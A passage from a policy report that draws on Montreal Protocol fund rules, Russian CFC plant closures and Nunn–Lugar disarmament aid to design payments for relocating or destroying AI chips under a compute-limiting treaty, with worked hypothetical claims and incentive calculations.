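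The fund also reduces its payment in proportion to any ownership from outside the Article 5 countries. If an American firm owns 40% of a factory in Mexico, the fund covers at most 60% of the factory's incremental cost. This stops contributors' money from going back to their own multinationals, which can usually afford the conversion.

The deduction can be large. In its May 2026 estimate of the fund's needs for 2027 to 2029, TEAP provisionally cut the money for manufacturing by 15% to allow for foreign ownership. Small businesses that qualify for the higher HFC ceilings must be entirely locally owned, so the deduction should not apply to them. In the HCFC program, countries had tended to leave companies with foreign owners until later stages. TEAP asked for guidance, and the parties prepared some in July (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). TEAP's estimate for the whole fund has since fallen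 from $1.28–1.76 billion to $1.23–1.69 billion, according to *Rwanda*, an allAfrica article on the talks in Kigali.

### A claim for 512 chips

An invented claim shows how the rules would work together. A cloud company in Malaysia has a cluster of 512 H100s. Malaysian shareholders own 60% of the company and an American investor owns the rest. Under the MIRI draft the cluster is too small to stay where it is, so the company moves it to a monitored facility across town.

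The move costs $400,000 and leaves the chips idle for 42 days. The fund accepts a cost of $2 for each hour that each chip is idle. Space in the new facility costs an extra $300,000 a year, and the fund covers two years of this. The company saves $250,000 a year over the same period by closing its old machine room.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Moving and reinstallation | $0.40 million |
| Idle time (512 chips × 42 days × 24 hours × $2) | $1.03 million |
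| Extra hosting for two years | $0.60 million |
| Savings over two years | −$0.50 million |
| Incremental cost | $1.53 million |
| Eligible share (60%) | $0.92 million |

The claim is above $500,000, so the Executive Committee would have to approve it. If an agency charged the average fee of 9.6% for handling it, the fund would spend about $1.01 million in total.

Two-thirds of the incremental cost depends on how the fund values idle time, and the Montreal rules give the least guidance on this. Two dollars an hour is a rental price, so it includes the company's profit, and applying it to every idle hour assumes that the chips would otherwise have been busy day and night. The fund might instead assume that the chips would have been busy 80% of the time, pay only for depreciation on the servers, or decide that idle time doesn't qualify at all.

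| How the fund values idle time | Idle cost | Incremental cost | Eligible payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rental price | $1.03 million | $1.53 million | $0.92 million |
| Rental price, chips busy 80% of the time | $0.83 million | $1.33 million | $0.80 million |
| Depreciation over three to six years, at $35,000 per chip with its server | $0.34–0.69 million | $0.84–1.19 million | $0.51–0.71 million |
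| Not eligible | $0 | $0.50 million | $0.30 million |

The highest payment for the same move by the same company is three times the lowest. Depreciation is probably the best default because it measures an actual loss to the owner, and an inspector can check it against purchase records without guessing what customers would have paid.

The other items are uncertain too. The moving cost is based on a short trip. Moving would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million at the rate used for the earlier worldwide estimate, 5 to 10% of the price of the servers. The savings depend on how many years the fund counts. If it counted four years of savings but only two years of hosting, the eligible payment would fall from $0.92 million to $0.62 million. If a quarter of the chips had arrived after the cut-off date, the company might lose a quarter of its payment.

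The ownership rule also makes the Malaysian shareholders bear most of the cost meant for the American investor. The fund pays the company, so the uncovered 40%, or $0.61 million, reduces the value of every share. The Malaysian shareholders bear 60% of that shortfall, about $0.37 million, unless the company has some way of charging all of it to the American investor.

### Where the rules fit chips badly

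A refrigerator maker that gives up HCFCs can still make and sell refrigerators, and the new chemical soon becomes an ordinary expense, so the fund can pay for the switch and then stop. Consolidation has no equivalent substitute technology. Rented space in a monitored facility comes fairly close for the Malaysian company, since the same chips can do most of the same work there. But a company that trained frontier models could not lawfully keep training them, whatever equipment the fund bought.

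Much of the Montreal list would be of little use to chip owners, because they would have no substitute to switch to. Few of them would need money for patents, royalties, retraining or research to adapt new technology to local conditions. A limited transition period is also harder to justify, because the extra rent would last as long as the treaty and a two-year limit would leave the owner to pay the rest. But a fund that paid indefinitely would be committing money that contributors had not yet agreed to provide. A single payment for several years of rent might be a workable compromise, though it should be smaller for old chips, which their owners would soon have retired anyway.

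The ownership rule would probably exclude most of the largest data centers in developing countries other than China, because American companies own so many of the world's chips and often build abroad. The American company's data center in Malaysia from the earlier example, with $850 million worth of chips, would receive nothing under this rule. That is reasonable treatment of the company, and it would make the fund much cheaper.

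The rule would be harder to defend where American and Chinese companies compete. The Montreal rule excludes owners from outside the Article 5 countries, which include China. If a chip fund kept both the rule and the country list, a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia could qualify in full while an American company's data center there got nothing. The United States would be unlikely to contribute on those terms. Requiring local ownership would treat the two companies alike, and the Multilateral Fund already requires it of small businesses that claim under the higher HFC ceilings.

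Excluding foreign owners would also leave the Malaysian government to register and inspect their data centers with no money for the work. The Multilateral Fund supports government work separately, paying each developing country at least $60,000 a year for "institutional strengthening", or support for the government's own work on the Protocol. A chip fund could pay for national registers and inspectors in the same way, whoever owned the chips. This part of the Montreal model would need much larger sums but little other change.

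The timetable may be the most awkward difference. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, almost twenty years after the fund opened, so a committee that met two or three times a year could examine projects before they began. The MIRI draft allows 120 days to move every covered cluster, so many owners would have moved before a similar committee first met.

A chip fund would therefore have to publish its rates in advance and check claims afterwards. A flat $3,000 for each H100 moved, reduced for foreign ownership, would cover the Malaysian company's claim almost exactly. The same rate would overpay a company that was back in operation within a week and underpay one that had to wait three months for space. The fund could correct the worst errors in a later audit. Owners would know roughly how much they would receive before deciding whether to register their chips.

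## Paying factories to close and checking that they did

Most Multilateral Fund projects help a factory switch from one chemical to another. The fund has also paid chemical makers to stop making a product altogether. Their position is closer to that of a chip owner who has to switch off or surrender hardware. The fund's production-closure agreements run for several years, like those for the HCFC phase-out, but they limit how much a country makes rather than how much it uses.

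A similar deal closed seven plants in Russia. Russia didn't count as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, so ten governments and the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, paid instead.

### What the producers received

China made about a third of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals in 1997. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China about $150 million to end CFC production by 2010. Later that year India agreed to do the same for $82 million. India's CFC makers would receive compensation for staying under an annual production ceiling that would fall from 22,588 tonnes in 1999 to zero in 2010, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*.

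India had asked for $250 million, and the World Bank had estimated the cost at $179 million. *To fix the hole* (Down To Earth, 2000) describes four years of debate over the amount. The settlement was a third of India's request and less than half of the World Bank's estimate, so bargaining probably influenced it at least as much as accounting did. India received $3.63 for each kilogram of annual production.

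The largest agreement came in 2013, when China accepted up to $385 million to end its production of HCFCs by 2030. At the time, China made 92% of the HCFCs produced in developing countries, and it would get $95 million in the first four years, according to UNEP (2013). The deal also covers factory capacity that China wasn't using. ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013) reports that the Chinese government expected the deal to prevent the emission of 4.3 million tonnes of HCFCs. That comes to about nine cents a kilogram, but this can't be compared with the Indian figure because the tonnage includes many years of avoided emissions.

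| Agreement | Sum | Schedule | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, CFCs | About $150 million | 1999 to 2010 | Output within yearly limits |
| India, CFCs | $82 million | 1999 to 2010 | Output within yearly limits |
| China, HCFCs | Up to $385 million | 2013 to 2030, with $95 million in the first four years | Production lines closed and dismantled |
| Russia, CFCs and halons | $27 million, including $24.7 million for producers | Planned for 2000, finished in mid-2001 | All seven plants closed permanently |

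Negotiators started from the amount the World Bank had first offered the companies, so the Russian total wasn't calculated from the plants' losses either. They meant it to cover only part of the cost. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) divides the $27 million total by the plants' 1995 output and gets $0.67 a kilogram. Dividing by 1997 output, which was much lower, gives $1.70, and dividing by the plants' full capacity gives about $0.20.

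One plant in Siberia had the capacity to make 30,000 tonnes of CFCs a year and made 384 tonnes in 1997. Paying the owner by capacity would have meant a large payment for equipment that was barely used, but paying by output would have given the owner little reason to dismantle the unused equipment. A chip fund would face the same choice between paying for the chips an owner has and paying for the work they do. Capacity is the better measure if the concern is what the chips could be used for, but it makes idle and obsolete hardware more valuable to its owner.

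### How Russia's plants closed

The seven companies would receive 30% of their money, about $7.4 million, after each had signed a closure agreement that the World Bank accepted. They would get the other 70%, about $17.3 million, after inspectors had verified that all seven plants were permanently closed. One slow company could delay the final payment to the other six, so each had a reason to press the rest.

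The money went from the donors to a trust fund at the World Bank, then to Russia's environment committee, which signed a separate agreement with each company. The Russian government agreed how to divide the $24.7 million among the companies and promised not to tax the payments directly. Before the grant could take effect, the government also had to ban production of the chemicals from 2000. The companies were therefore paid to obey a law that the government was ready to enforce anyway, which made refusing the deal much less attractive.

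Each company had to write a closure plan that listed its equipment, spare parts, raw materials, suppliers and yearly output since 1990. The company also had to state whether it would destroy each critical piece of machinery, store it, move it to another site, use it for a different product, or disable it and leave it in place. Independent experts, three of them chosen by the donors, reviewed the plans before the companies signed.

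The inspection plan relied on several kinds of evidence because a factory could falsify any one of them:

- Inspectors would sample storage tanks and check whether the pressure matched the chemical named in the records.
- They would search tank cars for carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, the raw materials for CFCs.
- They would compare deliveries of raw materials with production and shipping records, and interview staff from several departments.
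- They would examine the seals on disabled pipes and visit the places where the company had sent its old equipment.

Some later visits would be unannounced. The companies received their final payments after the inspectors had confirmed closure, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for another five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

The program worked, though about a year late. Production stopped at the end of 2000, and the plants had permanently closed their capacity by the middle of 2001, at a total cost of $26.2 million. But the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) shows that output doubled shortly before the closure, from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 tonnes in 2000. These figures weight each chemical by how much it damages ozone. The rise didn't earn the companies a larger grant, because the total was fixed. Producers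 and customers had a good reason to build up stocks before the ban, and the government had given major producers special quotas for that purpose in 1999.

A company had to repay its grant if it failed to close its plant or restarted production. The Russian government agreed to repay if production continued or resumed anywhere in the country, including at a factory outside the program. This gave the government a reason to look for factories that the World Bank's inspectors would never visit.

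Recovering money can be difficult. In a related project for companies that used the chemicals, a maker of medical sprays accepted new equipment, then said it would keep using CFCs for the time being. The World Bank's staff thought at least part of the grant should be recovered from the Russian government. By then the company had the equipment and the project had ended, so the bank could no longer hold back a final payment.

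### Yearly payments and penalties

The agreements with China and India last for a decade or more, so the fund pays them in yearly or multi-year instalments, called tranches. A country reports its production, independent auditors check the figures, and the Executive Committee decides whether to release the next tranche. If production is too high, the committee can withhold money, which is much easier than recovering it later.

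Many of the fund's agreements also deduct a fixed amount for each kilogram over the limit. With a $5 deduction, for example, a country that exceeded its limit by 20 tonnes would lose $100,000. In 2009, eighteen years after the fund opened, UNEP still listed penalty clauses and the conditions for releasing tranches among the issues under discussion. China then belonged to the committee's sub-group on production, together with Germany, Japan and the United States.

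India passed the obligation on to its four CFC makers by law. *The Ozone Depleting Substances (Regulation And Control) Rules, 2000* set annual limits and required the government to run a quota system. Companies that broke the rules faced the penalties in the fund's agreements. The government also had to verify how much of the chemicals went into making other products, a "feedstock" use that the Montreal Protocol doesn't limit because the process consumes the chemical.

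Feedstock, a chemical used as raw material for making others, is a weak point in any closure agreement because the same equipment can serve permitted and prohibited uses. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reports that China agreed in 2013 to dismantle the production lines that made HCFCs only for controlled uses, and to ensure that plants receiving money did not switch to feedstock. Data centers pose a similar problem because the same chips can run existing models and train new ones. A fund that paid an owner the full value of its chips would have to take them out of use completely. If the owner kept using them for permitted work, the fund should pay only for the value they lost.

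Audits can also cover only a small share of production lines. Under China's separate agreement on factories that use HCFCs, which UNIDO has published, the fund releases money after a check on a random sample of the lines converted that year. The sample must include at least 5% of the lines and account for at least 10% of the reduction in use. If a country reported 100 converted lines and ten still used the old chemical, a random sample of five would miss all ten about 58% of the time.

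### When destroying waste paid better than making the product

Making the refrigerant HCFC-22 creates a small amount of a waste gas called HFC-23. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate 14,800 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China Agrees to Massive Climate Mitigation*. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could burn the gas and sell carbon credits for the emissions they prevented.

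The credits were very valuable. *Chinese firms, WB ink deal on carbon emission* (Xinhua, 2005) reports that two Chinese companies signed contracts worth $930 million with a World Bank facility in December 2005. That is more than twice what the Multilateral Fund later offered to end HCFC production in all of China.

Burning the waste gas could earn a factory more than selling the refrigerant. As a rough example, a factory might make 1,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 and 30 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste. Under the Kyoto rules, each tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning the waste would earn 351,000 credits. At $10 each, the credits would bring in $3.5 million. The refrigerant, at $2 a kilogram, would bring in $2 million.

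Michael Wara calculated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He estimated that the credits would cost buyers about €4.7 billion by 2012, while paying the factories directly for the equipment to burn the gas would have cost less than €100 million.

In the scheme's defence, the factories did burn a very harmful gas that they would otherwise have released. The rules also limited credits to existing plants and their past production, so companies in developing countries couldn't build new factories to earn more. But plants still had a reason to keep making waste up to the limit. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found stronger evidence of abuse in Russia, which took part in a different Kyoto scheme. *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (2015) shows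 that plants raised their waste production to unprecedented levels once doing so could earn them more credits. The plants were in Perm and Kirovo-Chepetsk, where chemical companies had earlier received money to close their CFC lines.

Governments eventually changed the incentive. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013, and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol later required its parties to control HFC-23 emissions. The Multilateral Fund has approved four projects to control them. A company paid a fixed amount for equipment has no reason to make extra waste.

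It's still unclear how well the new duty works. Argentina, China, India and Mexico together reported generating 2,919 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024, but only China reported releasing any, about 938 tonnes. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) calls the other three countries' reports of zero emissions surprising, because studies have found appreciable emissions even from plants with the best available equipment.

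Scientists can check the world total by measuring the gas in the atmosphere, and they find more than countries report. The Protocol's parties discussed this gap in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged but did not require countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, and they asked their scientific panel for more analysis.

A fund for chips should therefore pay owners less than the cost of replacing the chip. If it offered $20,000 for a chip that sold for $15,000 in a country outside the treaty, people would soon import chips to sell to the fund. A fund that paid generous rent for idle chips could create the same problem more slowly, because owners would keep old hardware just to collect it.

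### CFC-11 came back after the factories had closed

China shut its last large CFC plants in 2007, more than two years early. But in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had risen after 2012. By 2014 to 2016 they were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher, an increase of around 25%. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but those leaks should have been declining, so someone was probably making it again.

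In *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They located the emissions using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of how wind carries gas. The region's annual emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, which would account for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The stations couldn't detect emissions from most other parts of the world well enough to locate the rest.

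The finding doesn't show that the factories in the 1999 agreement broke their promises. CFC-11 is fairly simple to make, and illegal producers could set up where auditors had no reason to go. The agreement had removed the known supply, but demand remained because foam manufacturers could save money by using CFC-11. China increased inspections and enforcement after the discovery, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. IGSD's *China Issues National Plan to Strengthen the Management of Ozone-Depleting Substances* describes the country's plan for 2025 to 2030, which includes controls on production, use, disposal and trade.

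The international response has been weaker. At the Kigali meeting, the parties discussed adding monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how countries would host them or on measures to improve licensing and reporting and fight illegal trade. The Environmental Investigation Agency is also worried that, in every year since 2014, developing countries have reported making more HCFCs than they used. The excess totals about 1.7 times their permitted use for 2025. Exports and stockpiles might explain some of it, but the national totals alone don't show where the chemicals went.

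### Why chips are easier to count than gas

One tonne of CFC-11 is chemically identical to another, so an inspector can't tell from the gas itself whether someone made it legally in 1995 or illegally in 2015. Chips are individual objects made by a few manufacturers, and they often have serial numbers. A fund could compare an owner's claim with the manufacturer's sales records and refuse to pay twice for the same chip. It could also list the chips that nobody had registered, which is impossible with cylinders of gas.

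Chips are also much harder to replace than CFC production capacity. An illegal CFC producer needs raw materials and fairly ordinary chemical equipment. A company that has surrendered its AI chips can't make new ones without an advanced chip factory, and there are few of those to watch. So destroying a chip is more likely to reduce the total number for good, as long as the treaty also controls new production.

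Serial numbers have limits, though. The MIRI draft calls only for "available" serial numbers. Owners can replace labels, and a number on a server may not identify every chip inside it. Sales records show who first bought a chip, so they may be of little help if the chip was later resold or smuggled. A fund would need the number stored in the chip's electronics as well as the one printed on the outside, and inspectors would have to run at least some of the chips to read the stored number.

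Chips are easier to count than CFCs were, but unreported ones may be harder to find. CFC-11 escapes and mixes with the air, so scientists hundreds of miles away could detect production that China hadn't reported. A hidden data center uses electricity and gives off heat, but a small cluster could look like many other kinds of computing or industry.

### A payment rule for chips

The Russian program paid 30% before closure and 70% afterwards, which is a sensible starting point for a fund that buys chips to destroy them. The fund could split the 30% again and pay part of it when owners register, because it can't do anything else until they do. The table uses an invented price of $15,000 a chip for a laboratory with 24 H100s.

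| Stage | Share | Payment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 10% | $36,000 | Serial numbers match sales records, and inspectors have seen the chips work |
| Transfer or sealing | 20% | $72,000 | A receipt from the monitored facility, or inspectors' seals at the owner's site |
| Destruction | 70% | $252,000 | A certificate for each chip destroyed under supervision |

The first payment should be large enough to make registration worthwhile and small enough that an owner can't profit by registering and disappearing with the chips. The last payment needs a deadline because the owner can't speed up the chips' destruction once the monitored facility has them. The fund should pay after perhaps 90 days even if the inspectors are behind schedule.

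These shares would work badly for a relocation. A laboratory that moves its chips and keeps using them has to pay the moving company long before any final inspection, and may not have the cash. The fund could pay most of the invoice on transfer and the rest once inspectors confirm that all the registered chips have arrived.

The Russian rule that every plant had to close before any could receive its final payment wouldn't work for thousands of small owners, because one dishonest owner could delay everyone else's final payment. It might work for a handful of large companies in one country, which could watch each other and would have enough cash to wait.

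Repayment would discourage owners from registering some chips and hiding the rest. Suppose the laboratory considers hiding eight of its 24 chips. It would give up $120,000 in payments, but each hidden chip might be worth $40,000 because legal ones had become scarce. If inspectors would confiscate any hidden chips they found, the laboratory would break even when:

**(1 − chance of discovery) × value of hidden chips = payments given up + chance of discovery × repayment**

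Without a repayment rule, hiding the chips is profitable unless the chance of discovery is at least 63%. If the laboratory also had to return the $240,000 it received for the other sixteen chips, a 36% chance would be enough to remove the expected profit. The rule does nothing about an owner who hides every chip, since that owner has no payment to return, and it does little about a company that has spent the money and gone bankrupt. Both cases would require fines or criminal penalties.

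The repayment period could be fairly short, since a hidden chip soon loses much of its value. Five years of monitoring, as the World Bank had in Russia, would cover most of a chip's working life.

It's harder to decide whether governments should also have to repay, as Russia would have. Having to repay would give them a reason to search beyond the owners already in the program. But it could also discourage them from reporting hidden clusters, because they would have to pay for each one. A reasonable compromise would be to charge only the owner if the government found and reported the cluster itself, and to charge the government too if foreign inspectors or another state found it.

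### Old chips presented for payment

A valid serial number proves that a chip is real, but not that its owner would have kept using it. Suppose a company bought a chip for $25,000 and expected it to last five years. If its value falls evenly, the chip is worth $5,000 after four years. A fund that paid a flat $15,000 per chip would overpay the company by $10,000, and companies would start looking for retired hardware to turn in. The Siberian plant raised a similar problem, because most of its 30,000 tonnes of capacity was idle.

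The cut-off date would stop owners from buying new chips just to collect the payment, but old chips would still qualify. The fund would therefore need to set a price for each chip model and lower it with age, and it should test that a chip works before paying that price. Broken chips should still earn the reduced price that Scher and colleagues suggest.

An auction could help the fund set those prices. The World Bank planned one for small Russian companies that used ozone-depleting chemicals, with grants of $50,000 to $250,000 going mainly to the bidders who offered the cheapest reductions. But if a chip fund bought the cheapest computing capacity first, it would mostly get chips whose owners were about to throw them away. It would have to hold separate auctions for chips of different ages, and might still overpay for the oldest ones.

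## Nunn–Lugar and the cost of destroying another state's weapons

While ten governments and the GEF were paying Russia's chemical companies to close, the United States was spending much larger sums through Nunn–Lugar to help the Russian military dismantle missiles, bombers and submarines. The program paid mainly for the work of destruction, because surplus missiles earned Russia nothing and it could not afford to scrap them safely in the 1990s. With AI chips, the main cost would be the value of the hardware the owner gives up, since an industrial shredder can destroy a server in minutes.

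Two related deals did compensate the owner for what it gave up. The United States bought fuel made from Russian weapons uranium, and Ukraine negotiated a package of fuel, aid and promises in return for the nuclear weapons on its territory.

### The 1991 law

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 left Congress worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar added their program to the U.S. Congress' *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991), which also dealt with transferring American tanks and artillery to NATO allies. The law let the president move up to $400 million from the 1992 defense budget into the program, as long as the money did not come from activities essential to military readiness. The president had to give Congress 15 days' notice before committing any of it.

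Before a Soviet successor state could receive help with destroying weapons, the president had to certify that it was committed to:

- investing substantial resources of its own in the work
- forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed
- keeping material from old nuclear warheads out of new ones
- helping the United States verify the destruction
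- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities.

Even the commitment test proved awkward, though a commitment is easier to certify than a record. In 2002 the Bush administration would not certify Russia, and new projects stopped for months until Congress allowed a waiver. Congress made the waiver permanent in the 2006 defense act and repealed the restrictions two years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. Withholding the money would have left in place the weapons the United States was paying to eliminate. A chip fund would have the same trouble enforcing any condition on a government whose chips worried the other parties.

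The law also told the president to encourage repayment in oil, minerals or industrial goods. In practice the program gave its help away.

### How the help reached Russia

In June 1992 the two governments signed an "umbrella agreement" with rules for the whole program. Russia agreed not to tax the aid, to protect the United States and its contractors from most liability claims, and to let American officials examine how it used the aid. Narrower agreements then listed the aid for each type of project and its maximum value. Under the one for strategic missiles, American auditors had to give 30 days' written notice and could make no more than three visits a year.

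Russia received little of the aid in cash. The Pentagon hired contractors, most of them American, to supply cranes, railcars, storage containers, training and whole disposal plants. Under the 1991 law, it was supposed to use American technology and technicians where feasible. Providing the aid this way made it harder to steal and easier to defend in Congress.

Much of the money never left the United States. In one Energy Department program, which found civilian research for former weapons scientists, nearly half the funds went to American nuclear weapons laboratories. After Russian taxes and fees, Russian institutes received about a third. Congress responded by limiting the American laboratories to 35% of the funds.

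The program started slowly even though it had enough money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the first $400 million in July 1992. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) reports no shortage of funds, but most of the money had not yet been assigned to a project. In October 1994 GAO still attributed the slow early spending partly to the time it took to negotiate agreements with the new states. A chip fund on the MIRI draft's 120-day timetable would not have time to negotiate liability, tax and audit terms with each country after the treaty entered into force, so the treaty itself would have to include them.

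### What the program spent and destroyed

Congress appropriated $4.7 billion for the Pentagon's program from 1992 to 2002, and the Congressional Research Service lists about $1.9 billion more for 2012 to 2015. If annual funding from 2003 to 2011 matched the average for 1992 to 2002, the total through 2015 was about $10.4 billion. The Energy Department received about $6.4 billion more between 1993 and 2014 to secure nuclear materials. Both totals include some later work outside the former Soviet Union.

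Destroying the missiles, bombers and submarines took a fairly small share of Nunn–Lugar funding. Congress appropriated about $1.8 billion for that work in Russia, $594 million in Ukraine, $65 million in Kazakhstan and $3 million in Belarus.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency in charge of the program, published the results in its *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) as most of the work in Russia was ending.

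| Item | Stock in about 1994 | Reduction by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
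| Chemical weapons agent, in tonnes | 39,986 | 4,128 | 5,477 |

A "deactivated" warhead is one that Russia no longer actively deployed. Russia dismantled warheads in its own plants, and the scorecard doesn't show how many it took apart. The figures for missiles and silos are firmer evidence of destruction, because the United States paid for much of the cutting and could see the remains. A chip fund's accounts would also need to distinguish removal from destruction, since a chip that has left its owner's data center may still work.

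The program also built something like a monitored facility. The United States spent $387 million building a store at Mayak, in the Urals, for plutonium and uranium from up to 25,000 dismantled warheads. The first wing was ready in December 2003, but no material arrived until July 2006.

### Buying the uranium

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium over twenty years. Around 90% of weapons uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Russian plants diluted it with uranium containing much less of that isotope, to reach the 4 or 5% used in ordinary power stations. Each tonne of weapons uranium made roughly 30 tonnes of fuel. By the time the last shipment arrived in December 2013, Russia had used up enough material for about 20,000 warheads. For much of the period, the fuel supplied around a tenth of American electricity.

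The two governments first valued the deal at about $12 billion, or $24,000 for each kilogram of weapons uranium. By most accounts, Russia eventually received closer to $17 billion. American power companies covered most of this by buying the fuel, so the deal cost taxpayers very little. Russia earned money only when it delivered the fuel, and the buyer could measure what arrived.

The choice of the United States Enrichment Corporation as buyer caused trouble. It belonged to the government when the deal began and became a private company in 1998. It made its own fuel, which competed with the Russian deliveries, and had a commercial interest in paying Russia as little as possible. The two sides argued repeatedly over prices, and a dispute about the natural uranium in the fuel interrupted deliveries until Congress provided $325 million to buy some of that uranium.

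A chip fund could also recover some of its money by renting out the chips for work the treaty still allowed. Suppose it bought the laboratory's 24 H100s at the invented price of $15,000 each, or $360,000 in total. If it rented them out at $2 an hour for 80% of the time, they would earn about $336,000 in the first year before electricity and staff. The laboratory could do the same calculation and would probably ask for more than $15,000 per chip. Rents might also fall as the chips aged. But even a partial recovery would let the fund buy more hardware with the same contributions.

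The comparison is weaker for hardware that has to be destroyed, because it cannot then be rented out. Software limits on chips are also easier to reverse than the conversion of weapons uranium into reactor fuel. Turning the fuel back into weapons material takes an enrichment plant, whereas someone who seized a monitored facility might be able to remove a software limit and use the chips for training.

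### Ukraine's price for giving up its warheads

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Russia controlled their launch, so Ukraine probably could not have fired them without a long technical effort. But their uranium was valuable, and the United States and Russia both badly wanted them gone. In January 1994, after two years of bargaining, the three countries' presidents agreed on the core of a settlement.

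| Part of the settlement | Provider |
|---|---|
| Reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, as initial compensation for the uranium in the warheads | Russia |
| $60 million to Russia toward making that fuel, as an advance on the uranium purchase | United States |
| At least $175 million in Nunn–Lugar aid | United States |
| Relief on oil and gas debts, for smaller warheads that Ukraine had already sent to Russia | Russia |
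| Assurances to respect Ukraine's borders, signed in Budapest in December 1994 | Russia, United States, United Kingdom |

Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months while Russia sent fuel for Ukraine's power stations, so neither side had to hand over everything first. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. The Congressional Research Service credits the promise of American aid with helping to win the agreement.

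The assurances failed when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Historians still disagree about whether Ukraine could have kept and maintained the warheads, and whether they would have protected it. It seems clear that Ukraine could check the fuel when it arrived but had no way to enforce a promise about its borders twenty years later.

Some governments would face a similar choice under a chip treaty. A country might surrender its only large data center in return for guaranteed computing time abroad. If the provider later cut off access, the country could not easily get its chips back. The country would be safer if it kept legal ownership of the hardware or received enough money at the start to replace the computing time.

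### The rocket-fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk

Many of Russia's missiles ran on liquid fuel, which workers had to drain before cutting up the missiles. Russia asked for help disposing of 30,000 tonnes of the toxic fuel heptyl and 123,000 tonnes of the oxidizers that make it burn. The first plan was to supply incinerators. In 1994 the Pentagon decided to convert the fuel into commercial chemicals instead, and the following year it hired the American company Thiokol to build the equipment for a site at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

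By early 2002 the plant was nearly finished and due to open in July. Then Russian officials told the Pentagon that the fuel was gone. Russia had been using it to launch commercial satellites.

The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) puts spending on the fuel plant and an unfinished oxidizer plant at $95.5 million. The Pentagon had also spent $41.7 million to move and store the chemicals. It was still paying more than $197,000 a month to guard and maintain the unused plant, and expected to recover perhaps $3 million by selling the valuable parts.

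No agreement required Russia to deliver the fuel or set a penalty if it didn't. Russia's armed forces owned the fuel, but the Pentagon's partner by then was the Russian space agency, whose project manager said he had not known about the sales until December 2001. American officials had no right to inspect Russia's fuel tanks and had never asked for one.

They could inspect the containers they had supplied, but had not done so since June 1999. Even then, inspectors lacked the equipment and training to open the containers safely, so they checked the serial numbers against a list and asked the Russians what was inside. Similarly, the label on a closed server would prove little about the chips inside.

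In December 1992 Russian officials told the United States that they planned to use some of the fuel for space launches, though they expected to need only 3,000 tonnes. Nine months later, the United States signed an agreement that let Russia sell launches to foreign customers. Russia launched 102 rockets with this fuel between 1995 and June 2002, burning 12,500 tonnes, and may have used much more in engine tests. American policy had helped give the waste fuel a commercial use while the Pentagon was building a plant to dispose of it.

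The missiles were still out of service and much of the dangerous fuel was gone, so the loss was financial. A second project failed soon afterwards. The Pentagon had hired Lockheed Martin to develop a plant for burning solid-fuel rocket motors, first planned for Perm and then for Votkinsk, where local opposition helped to stop it. The two failures together cost almost $200 million, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), or about 11% of the money Congress appropriated for destroying strategic weapons in Russia.

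The Pentagon then began holding regular reviews with its Russian partners and asked them to commit legally to using the aid for its intended purpose. The Defense Department's inspector general recommended adding penalties, but the Pentagon's policy office replied that they might not be good policy. Russia could have refused the aid altogether, which would have left the missiles in place.

### Did the aid pay for new Russian weapons?

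Critics argued that every dollar the United States spent on dismantling old missiles let Russia spend a dollar on new ones. Russia did keep modernizing, and deployed a new intercontinental missile, the Topol-M, even when money was short in the 1990s. It had also promised to remove many of the old launchers under the START arms control treaty, so without American aid it would presumably have had to pay for some of the dismantling itself.

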